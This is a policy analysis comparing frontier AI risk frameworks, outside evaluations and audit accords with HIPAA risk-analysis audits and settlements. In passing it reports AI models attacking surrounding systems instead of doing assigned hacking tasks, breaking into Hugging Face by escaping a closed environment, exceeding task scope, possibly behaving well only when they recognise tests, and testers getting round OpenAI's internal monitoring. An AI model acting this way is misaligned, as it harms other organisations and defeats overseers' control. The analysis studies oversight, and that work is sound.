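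OpenAI also tested for the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face. It gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none, which is a big improvement. The upper limit on Astra's true rate depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 300 tests would put the rate below about 1 per cent, but no attempts in 20 would only put it below about 14 per cent.

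Anthropic takes the last steps in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It must analyse the residual risk for each threat model and explain whether the benefits justify the risks overall. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If their case rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve. Specific people are therefore responsible for each decision, which the clinics with template manuals could not show. But the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, and so has a strong interest in concluding that the benefits justify the risks.

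### The case for and against numerical risk limits

A developer can follow all these steps without deciding how much risk is too much. SB 53 defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely one must be before the risk is unacceptable. A numerical risk limit would fill this gap. For example, a developer might promise to keep the total yearly chance of a catastrophe from all its models below one in 10,000.

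The best reason for such a limit is that people can agree on words while disagreeing about the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also claims that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 1 per cent chance of misalignment and a 75 per cent chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a risk of 0.25 per cent. Another reader takes them to mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent, which leaves 2.25 per cent. Both readers think they accept Anthropic's claims, but the second reader's estimate of the risk is nine times the first's.

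Numerical risk ratings can also be combined across models. If a developer releases ten models and accepts a "low" risk of 0.5 per cent on each, it has accepted a total risk of almost 5 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. Someone who reads ten assessments that all end in "low" is unlikely to work out that total. A limit written down beforehand is also harder to relax once a model is finished.

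The main objection is that nobody knows how likely the harms are. The hospital department had a log of lost laptops, but there is no log of AI catastrophes, so the estimate has to come from expert judgement and guesses about attackers. Testing can't supply it, because establishing even a modest failure rate would take too many tests without a failure. Testing may not help at all if models behave well because they recognise a test, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may do this more often than the company believes.

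A limit would also give staff a reason to adjust their guesses. Suppose the estimated risk is the product of five uncertain factors, and people who want to release the model choose a value a third lower for each. Each choice might look defensible, but together they cut the estimate by 87 per cent. Coglianese and Lazer described the same incentive in firms that would rather not discover expensive problems, though here the firm only has to change the numbers in a spreadsheet.

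Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. Its point that the total risk depends on every developer is a better argument for applying a limit to all of them than for having none. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

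The objections are much weaker for things that a developer can count. A framework could set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks in a test of a stated size, or a maximum time before somebody stops a model that misbehaves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes close to setting the second limit. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing worrying activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary and staff can't conclusively dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor with the logs could check whether they do. The two periods add up to an hour, which would have been fast enough to interrupt the break-ins of 2026. Those took from about ten hours to several days, though a faster model may leave less time.

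Giving a range for the probability of a catastrophe, with reasons, is more honest than giving a single figure. A developer could still promise to act if the top of the range exceeds a limit, which would stop it from choosing the more convenient end. Outsiders would need to be able to challenge the estimates behind the range.

### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

In 2026 two developers announced findings serious enough to show whether such ratings change decisions. After evaluating Astra for a few days and consulting experts, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding and a pause on all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. These controls included isolated test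 environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the model's weights.

The table follows what OpenAI found and did, according to its three announcements and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Finding or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Its models had attacked another company | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
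| 18 August | Much of the work still did not meet the controls | Kept many workloads and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | It had new safety and security requirements in place for the large run | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient and planned a release with limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version, fell short on safety | Decided not to release it |

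Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically over cyber concerns. The finding changed decisions, and OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses. A company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen a measure that used fewer resources.

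How much of the slowdown came from the assessment is harder to determine. The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, though press accounts can easily conflate it with the Astra finding. OpenAI attributes the longer hold on its largest training run to both events and to rapid progress in its research. Only the pause of non-compliant Astra work and the extra monitoring clearly followed from the finding of 7 August. The break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to tighten its security, and nobody can know whether the finding alone would have been enough.

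OpenAI also did less than its framework seemed to promise. It had committed to halting development of any model that reached the Critical level, but it paused only the work that fell short of the new controls. The large training run had resumed four days before OpenAI confirmed the rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, and on that reading OpenAI complied. Either way, OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It gave conditions for resuming work, which are more useful than an arbitrary date, but none of its three announcements identifies who decided that the conditions had been met.

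The decision in late September is better evidence that an assessment can stop a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. According to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the problem was that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for being far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within scope. If OpenAI had relied on that earlier result, it would have released a model with a fault that its predecessor did not seem to have. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

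### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The other finding concerned the pace of Anthropic's research as a whole. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research covers a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also covers a doubled rate of progress, observed or expected, if the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. A doubled rate means two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

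Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold in its S-1, the registration statement describing a company's business and risks that it must file before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it concluded that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

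These statements are compatible, because the threshold counts expected progress. Benchmarks measure acceleration only after researchers have finished the work that produced it, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. The measurements were also very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. But outsiders find a forecast hard to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

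The policy does attach consequences to the threshold. Anthropic plans to:

- pursue ambitious research into defending itself against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess the alignment of its models systematically
- become better at finding jailbreaks itself than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them
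- publish its progress on all this in Risk Reports, subject to outside review

None of these obliges the company to stop or slow down. Anthropic sets out much of this work in its safety roadmap, and describes the goals there as public goals and "not hard commitments". It promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Even then, it would delay only as much as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

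Anthropic had also finished some of the work before the announcement. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its jailbreak-finding goal on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers. The statement of 10 November can't have caused this, but the threshold may have, since Anthropic chose the goal in February partly to prepare for more sophisticated attackers. Preparing a safeguard before the danger arrives is better than rushing to build one afterwards, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the finding changed anything or the company simply carried on with its plans.

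The one consequence that sounds compulsory may also not apply. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold. But in November Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold while its newest released model had not. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any model that triggers the compulsory review. Anthropic may well seek a review anyway, and its policy commits it to work towards making such reviews regular practice. This is the same kind of gap as OpenAI's undefined "long-range autonomy", and Anthropic could close it with one sentence.

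Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. The share sale went ahead. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, gave 19 November as the first day of trading. It also reported that the day before, the Future of Life Institute and prominent signatories had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. By the end of the month, Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

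Less than a month is a short time to judge by, and the promised reports may contain real changes. But OpenAI's finding had quicker effects partly because it concerned a particular model, so staff could list the activities involving that model and stop some of them. A company's overall rate of progress isn't a single activity that someone can stop. For a threshold based on that rate to change a decision, the policy has to name the activity that will stop or slow down, who will stop it, and what would allow it to resume. Anthropic could require, for example, that once it meets the threshold, no model may work unsupervised on training its successor until the logging of that work is complete and a named executive has signed to confirm it.

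## Checks by auditors and outside evaluators

An executive's signature is more credible when someone with no stake in the result has checked the logs behind it. Under HIPAA, mainly government auditors and hired consultants have done the outside checks of risk assessments, and neither arrangement has worked very well. Frontier AI developers have also begun to allow outside evaluations, largely on their own terms.

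### What OCR's audits left unchecked

*The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) reviews how OCR ran its audits between 2016 and 2020. The Inspector General's staff read 30 of the 207 final audit reports, all on hospitals and health systems, as well as OCR's procedures and its contracts with the firms that helped with the audits.

OCR's published protocol has 180 elements, but the audits covered only eight: three on privacy, three on breach notices, and the other two on risk analysis and risk management. No organisation faced all eight, and a hospital that OCR audited on security had to answer for only the last two. None of the eight was a physical or technical safeguard, such as a locked server room or an encrypted disk.

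OCR sensibly chose those two security duties because its 2012 audits had shown that organisations struggled with them. It also planned a smaller number of comprehensive on-site audits but never carried them out. An on-site auditor can inspect a laptop to see whether its disk is encrypted instead of relying, as a desk auditor must, on what the hospital uploads.

OCR's follow-up was weaker than its audits. It did not require organisations to fix the problems auditors found or prove that they had fixed them. It identified serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but opened only one follow-up review under the Security Rule and two under the Privacy and Breach Notification Rules. It had no written criteria for deciding when to open a follow-up review.

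An organisation with serious problems had at most about a 4 per cent chance of a follow-up review. If such a review would cost it $1 million in penalties and legal fees, the expected cost of ignoring the auditors was at most about $43,000. An organisation that considered only money would not make a repair that cost more than that. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, organisations faced almost no penalty for planning without acting.

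The Inspector General inferred from the audits' narrow scope and the lack of follow-up that OCR's oversight had not been effective at improving cybersecurity. Nobody measured the hospitals' security before and after the audits, and some hospitals may have fixed their problems without OCR asking.

### OCR's reply and the Inspector General's answer

OCR blamed much of this on a lack of money. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2023, annual complaints to OCR rose from 11,426 to 46,401 and annual reports of large breaches rose from 2 to 721, while its investigative staff shrank from 130 people to 91. Complaints per investigator rose from 88 to about 510, though these include civil rights cases as well as HIPAA ones. OCR agreed to audit physical and technical safeguards, but only with appropriate funding.

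OCR rejected a recommendation to set standards for fixing problems on time. It said it had designed the audits as voluntary technical help, and that organisations might refuse to take part if an audit could lead to a penalty. It also said it lacked the power to force repairs. An organisation can pay a civil money penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective action plan, the list of repairs that usually comes with a settlement. OCR cannot seek an injunction, a court order requiring or forbidding an action, and had asked Congress for that power.

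The Inspector General replied that paying a penalty does not release an organisation from the Security Rule, so it still has to fix the problem. The office supported OCR's request to Congress and told OCR in the meantime to warn audited organisations that uncorrected problems could lead to compliance reviews and penalties.

The Inspector General is right about the law, but a duty to fix problems has little effect if nobody checks that they were fixed. OCR's worry about participation is partly reasonable, because people tell an adviser things they would hide from a prosecutor. But Congress ordered periodic audits to ensure compliance, and voluntary audits will tend to miss the organisations with the most to hide. If an organisation refuses an audit, OCR could treat the refusal as a reason to open a compliance review, where the law requires cooperation.

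OCR told the Inspector General that it would start a smaller round of audits in late 2024. In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General marked three of its four recommendations as implemented: to cover physical and technical safeguards, to define when an audit should lead to a compliance review, and to measure whether audits improve security. It closed the fourth, on timely repair, as "unimplemented", and OCR still has no standard for getting problems fixed on time. The Inspector General's entries contain no ratings from the new audits, so they are evidence that procedures improved, but not that risk analyses did.

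### Why hiring a consultant did not help

Many organisations had already paid an outsider to examine their security. In the 2016-2017 audits, HHS found that firms hired to do the risk analysis also frequently failed to meet the requirement. Even a competent consultant can produce a poor analysis because of the terms of the contract.

The client decides what the consultant examines. If a clinic asks for an analysis of its patient record system, the consultant may never look at an old server in the basement. Asking about other equipment takes unpaid time and might annoy the client.

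The client also has trouble judging what it has bought. Suppose one firm charges $2,000 to put the clinic's name on a standard report, and another charges $15,000 to trace every copy of its patient data. The clinic hired a consultant because it lacked the expertise to do the work, so it may not be able to tell the difference. If OCR rarely checks either firm's work, the cheaper firm will win a lot of business.

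Even a thorough consultant leaves when the job ends. The clinic still has to take the five unencrypted laptops away from the nurses, and the consultant has no authority to make it. The clinic also remains legally responsible if the analysis is bad, while the consultant mainly risks its reputation and perhaps a claim from the client.

A better contract would let the consultant add systems to the list and see the purchase invoices and network logs, and it would pay for a second visit to check the repairs. AI developers are less likely than clinics to buy a bad assessment by mistake because they know their own technology far better, but they could still buy a narrow one on purpose.

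### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outside evaluator's access can vary. While reviewing an early report on sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR (2025) asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. It judged the company's redactions justified on balance. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text.

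A review in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had assessed the risks of automated AI research in its February Risk Report, relying partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

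Anthropic then gave METR much more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Studying this one question at one company took the equivalent of one person working for roughly half a year.

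METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It based this estimate partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

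When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

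Anthropic's reason is good if the evidence contained research methods, since publishing them could speed up the progress that worries METR. But readers also have to trust that the evidence contained them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolated from the findings that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself. He called the extrapolation naive, and outsiders cannot test it against the evidence Anthropic withheld.

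### What the August risk report left out

METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, with access to both the public and private versions. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

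The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress was a factor of 2. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the company was below that threshold, even though, according to the private version, it might have been above it. METR, whose own calculation had given 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which understated how close the company was to the threshold. METR still agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. An outside reviewer can therefore accept a company's conclusion about risk and still find fault with how it described the evidence.

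Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that the assessment may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already begun to revise its public statements.

### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the evidence

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
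| OCR's desk audits | The government | OCR | Documents that the organisation uploads | The organisation and OCR, with combined results for the public |
| A clinic's consultant | The clinic | The clinic | What the contract covers | The clinic, and OCR if it asks |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic, by inviting METR | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | The public, apart from what Anthropic redacts |

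METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It is also unlikely to need free access to models to survive, since METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026.

METR's work depends on invitations. Anthropic could choose a more agreeable evaluator next time, or none, and METR would lose the data that makes its work valuable. OCR has a similar problem with voluntary audits, since fewer organisations may take part if the auditor is strict. The evidence so far is encouraging. METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and by August its staff were working inside the company. But one company's tolerance of criticism is a weak basis for checks on a whole industry,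 especially once that company has shareholders who may dislike bad news.

Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so a developer has a fair reason to check the evaluator's security before sharing them, though it could also use security as an excuse to withhold access.

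A regulator, or a second evaluator bound to secrecy, could read the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public and confirm that the redactions were necessary and that the conclusions followed from the evidence. California officials could not make this check under SB 53, because the state receives only summaries of internal-use assessments. Signatories to the EU Code, by contrast, send the AI Office a full report on each model.

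### Outside review under the EU Code and the White House Accord

The EU Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each new model it covers, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed. A developer that searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

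The exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but a developer could exploit it by setting terms that no good evaluator would accept. The developer still chooses the evaluator. The Code's outside evaluators also mainly test models, so they might not have seen the internal trends that METR studied at Anthropic.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines.

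*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is due to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

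Under the controls, the companies are to monitor their models "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description of unexpected access quite well, and an auditor could test the controls by trying to get a model out of a closed environment.

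The company will write the standards for its own audit, and the auditor will arrive a month before they are due. If the standards only call for staff to monitor models "where appropriate", an auditor can truthfully report full compliance. An auditor hired early could point out such wording in a draft, but it would then be auditing standards it had helped to write.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a similar objection. The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties to the developer, explain their methods, list what they excluded and submit to independent quality review. Her firm sells assurance services for AI and would probably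 gain from such rules, but the gap she describes is real. The clinics' experience with consultants suggests that some companies would exploit it.

Her list could also include two protections for the auditor's independence. An auditor needs the right to choose some of what it examines, because even one that lists what its audit excluded may not know about things the company never mentioned. The auditor should also be hard to dismiss, because if a company can replace its auditor after one bad report, the next one has a reason to be lenient even if the company never pressures it.

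### What each kind of check can detect

An outside checker can read documents, test the system or examine the organisation's internal data. The table compares these three checks in the clinic and AI cases.

| Kind of check | In the clinic | At an AI developer | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | A reader notices that the risk analysis never mentions laptops | METR finds that a conclusion rests on a weak staff survey | Facts that the authors left out of every document |
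| Testing | A tester switches on a laptop and finds the disk unencrypted | Testers find ways round a company's monitoring system | Dangers outside the system under test, and rare failures |
| Access to internal data | An investigator finds the basement server in the network logs | METR finds that a private estimate is less reassuring than the public wording | Events that nobody recorded, and records that nobody handed over |

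Document review is the cheapest of these checks, and it is good at exposing bad arguments but often misses false statements. OCR's auditors could see that a clinic had sent a template, but a well-written analysis that omitted the server would have looked fine to them. Their requests for proof that safeguards were in place helped only if the proof was genuine and covered the right systems.

Testing can show that a document is wrong. In October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, finished three weeks of attacks on the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its internal models, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems and also found several. Each company had presumably looked for such flaws itself, so a few weeks of outside work can add a lot to a company's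 own checks.

Evaluators can also run a sound test and miss a risk that lies outside what they tested. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, before the model's release. The next month, OpenAI disclosed that the model was among those that had broken into Hugging Face. The models' escape from OpenAI's closed environment depended on a flaw in that environment as well as on their abilities, and an evaluator who tests only the model has little chance of finding such a flaw.

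Access to internal data can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Sometimes a company finds them while gathering the data an evaluator requested. Anthropic came across the transcripts of its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR, after its own search had missed them. But the data can be hard to interpret. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. A dishonest company could also choose which records to share, so the evaluator should be able to search some of the company's records directly.

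Deep checks of this kind are much more practical for AI than for health care. OCR has fewer than 100 investigators to cover every hospital, clinic and insurer in the country, so it could never put two people in each for eleven weeks. Doing the same at all six companies in the accord would take about three person-years. The constraint is finding people with the right skills whom the companies will let in.

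Evaluators also need to check whether the problems they found have been fixed. The testers who bypassed OpenAI's monitoring could return after a few months and repeat the attacks that had worked, which would take less time than finding them did. The company would have to explain any attack that still succeeded. If none did, it would have proof of the fix, which OCR did not require from hospitals.

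## Investigations, settlements and penalties

OCR demands more proof that problems have been fixed from the organisations it investigates than from those it audits. To settle a case, it usually makes the organisation redo its risk analysis under supervision. Recent agreements also require OCR to approve the organisation's plan to reduce the risks. But few organisations reach a settlement, and those that do have usually had a breach several years earlier.

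### How a HIPAA case runs

Most security cases start with a breach. An organisation must report a breach that affects 500 or more people to HHS within 60 days of discovering it, and OCR investigates every one reported, as Thomson Reuters notes. A complaint or a news story can also start a case. OCR opened its review of the health insurer Anthem in February 2015, eight days after media reports of a cyberattack and a month before Anthem's formal notice.

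Investigators then request documents, as OCR's auditors did. After a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment to release it, investigators first look for a documented risk analysis covering all ePHI, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. Unlike the auditors, they also know where the attackers got in. If the attackers came in through the old server in the basement, investigators only have to check whether the analysis mentions it.

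When OCR finds a likely violation, it usually negotiates a settlement. According to HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, the organisation accepts certain obligations and reports on them, generally for three years, and may also pay money. It admits no liability, and HHS drops its claims on condition that the organisation completes its corrective action plan. If the two sides can't agree, HHS can impose a civil money penalty, which the organisation can appeal.

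In December 2025 HHS signed such an agreement with Consociate, an Illinois company that administers employers' health plans. Attackers had tricked their way in with a phishing attack and spent six months in its network before they locked some of its systems. Consociate agreed to the following steps:

1. Within 30 days, it proposes the scope and method of a new risk analysis, which HHS must approve.
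2. Within 60 days of that approval, it submits the analysis, based on a complete inventory of its locations, hardware, software and data.
3. HHS recommends changes, and Consociate has 30 days for each revision until HHS approves the analysis.
4. Within another 60 days, it submits a risk management plan with a timeline, which also needs approval.
5. Within 30 days of approval, it adopts the plan and starts carrying it out.
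6. It rewrites its policies, trains its staff and reports to HHS every year.

If Consociate breaks the agreement, it has 30 days to fix the problem or show a reasonable timetable for doing so. After that, HHS can impose a penalty for the original failure and for any other violation, whereas OCR's audits carried no threat of penalties.

The weakest part of the agreement is how Consociate proves it has done the work. An officer signs statements that the company is implementing its policies, that staff have completed their training and that the reports are accurate. HHS can demand the underlying records, but the agreement doesn't schedule a visit or a test of the company's systems. Signed statements can be poor evidence of compliance. HIPAA Journal describes allegations that HNFS, a contractor for the US military's health programme, certified full compliance with its security requirements three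 times between 2015 and 2017 while ignoring reports from internal and external auditors.

### What was missing and what OCR ordered

The table covers Anthem's 2018 settlement, a small addiction clinic's settlement in February 2026, and the four ransomware settlements that HHS announced together in April 2026.

| Organisation | People affected | What OCR found missing | Repair ordered | Payment | Payment per person |
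|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthem | 78.8 million | A risk analysis of the whole enterprise, plus adequate log reviews, incident response and access controls | New analysis approved by HHS, and revised policies on logs and access | $16 million | $0.20 |
| Top of the World Ranch | 1,980 | An accurate and thorough risk analysis | New analysis, risk management plan, policies and yearly training | $103,000 | $52 |
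| Axia Women's Health | 37,989 | The same | New analysis and risk management plan | $320,000 | $8.42 |
| Assured Imaging | 244,813 | The same, and timely notice to patients | New analysis and risk management plan | $375,000 | $1.53 |
| Consociate | 136,539 | The same | New analysis and risk management plan, both approved by HHS | $225,000 | $1.65 |
| SG Health Plan | 9,316 | The same | New analysis and risk management plan, both approved by HHS | $245,000 | $26 |

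According to HHS (2026), an attacker used phishing to gain access to one email account at Top of the World Ranch, and the clinic concluded that the data of 1,980 patients had been compromised. The breach led to enforcement action, and OCR will monitor the clinic's corrective measures for two years, as it will for the four organisations in the April settlements.

HHS rarely publishes what was wrong with a risk analysis. Other organisations can't learn much from a finding that one "failed to conduct an accurate and thorough risk analysis", because it could describe an organisation that had no analysis, had only a template, or did careful work that missed a server. The finding against Anthem was more specific. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2018) reported that OCR had found no enterprise-wide analysis, which at least identifies a problem with scope.

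HHS's *SG Health Plan Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan* requires a full inventory before the new analysis begins. The health plan must then document how well it protects itself in five areas: network segmentation, network infrastructure, vulnerability scanning, logging and alerts, and software patches. It must also check whether it is separate enough from the energy company whose employees it covers, presumably because an intruder in the company's network might be able to reach the health plan's data.

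Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* points out that such orders resemble the proposed Security Rule, which would also require inventories and more specific technical checks. OCR is already getting some of what the new rule would require, but only from organisations that settle.

Anthem's agreement was weaker on risk management than the newer ones with Consociate and SG Health Plan, which both need approval for their risk management plans as well as their analyses. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* (2018) required HHS to approve the scope of Anthem's new analysis and then the analysis itself. But Anthem only had to feed the results into its existing process for reducing risks within 150 days, and show HHS the documentation on request. Two agreements don't establish a general change of policy, but the newer wording at least addresses a problem found in the audits, where organisations had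 planned to encrypt their data and never did.

### The size and timing of payments

Payments bear little relation to the number of people affected. MMG Fusion, a software company whose breach affected 15 million people, paid $10,000 in March 2026, or less than a tenth of a cent per person, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. HHS's regulations require OCR to consider an organisation's financial condition, so a low payment may be sensible in a particular case. But a hospital manager can't work out from past settlements what a poor risk analysis would cost.

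Private lawsuits can cost far more than OCR settlements. Attackers stole sensitive clinical photographs of patients from Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania and posted them online when the network did not pay the ransom quickly enough. The network agreed to pay $65 million in a class action and, two years later, in October 2026, agreed to pay OCR $800,000 (Fisher, 2026, *Ransomware Fallout*). Anthem's class action cost $115 million, as HealthLeaders reported, about seven times its payment to OCR. These lawsuits give large organisations a stronger financial reason to avoid breaches than OCR does, but they depend on finding victims who can sue.

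The cases are also slow. Assured Imaging reported its attack in May 2020, and HHS announced the settlement almost six years later. The health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts reported a ransomware attack in January 2022, according to its agreement with HHS, and settled in June 2026 for $450,000. Health Fitness, a wellness company, discovered a breach in June 2018 but had no adequate risk analysis until January 2024, according to the law firm AGG's *OCR Announces Fifth Settlement Under Its Risk Analysis Initiative*. With a similar delay in an AI case, investigators could finish examining a model long after its developer had replaced it.

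### The Risk Analysis Initiative

The settlement with Health Fitness is part of the Risk Analysis Initiative, which OCR started under the Biden administration and continued under President Trump. OCR hopes the initiative will prevent breaches that result from poor or missing risk analyses, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Breach Settlements, OCR Continues to Call Out Weak Risk Analyses*. The first settlement came in October 2024, when an ambulance service in Oklahoma paid $90,000. HHS (2026) counts the settlement with Spencer Gifts' health plan as the fourteenth.

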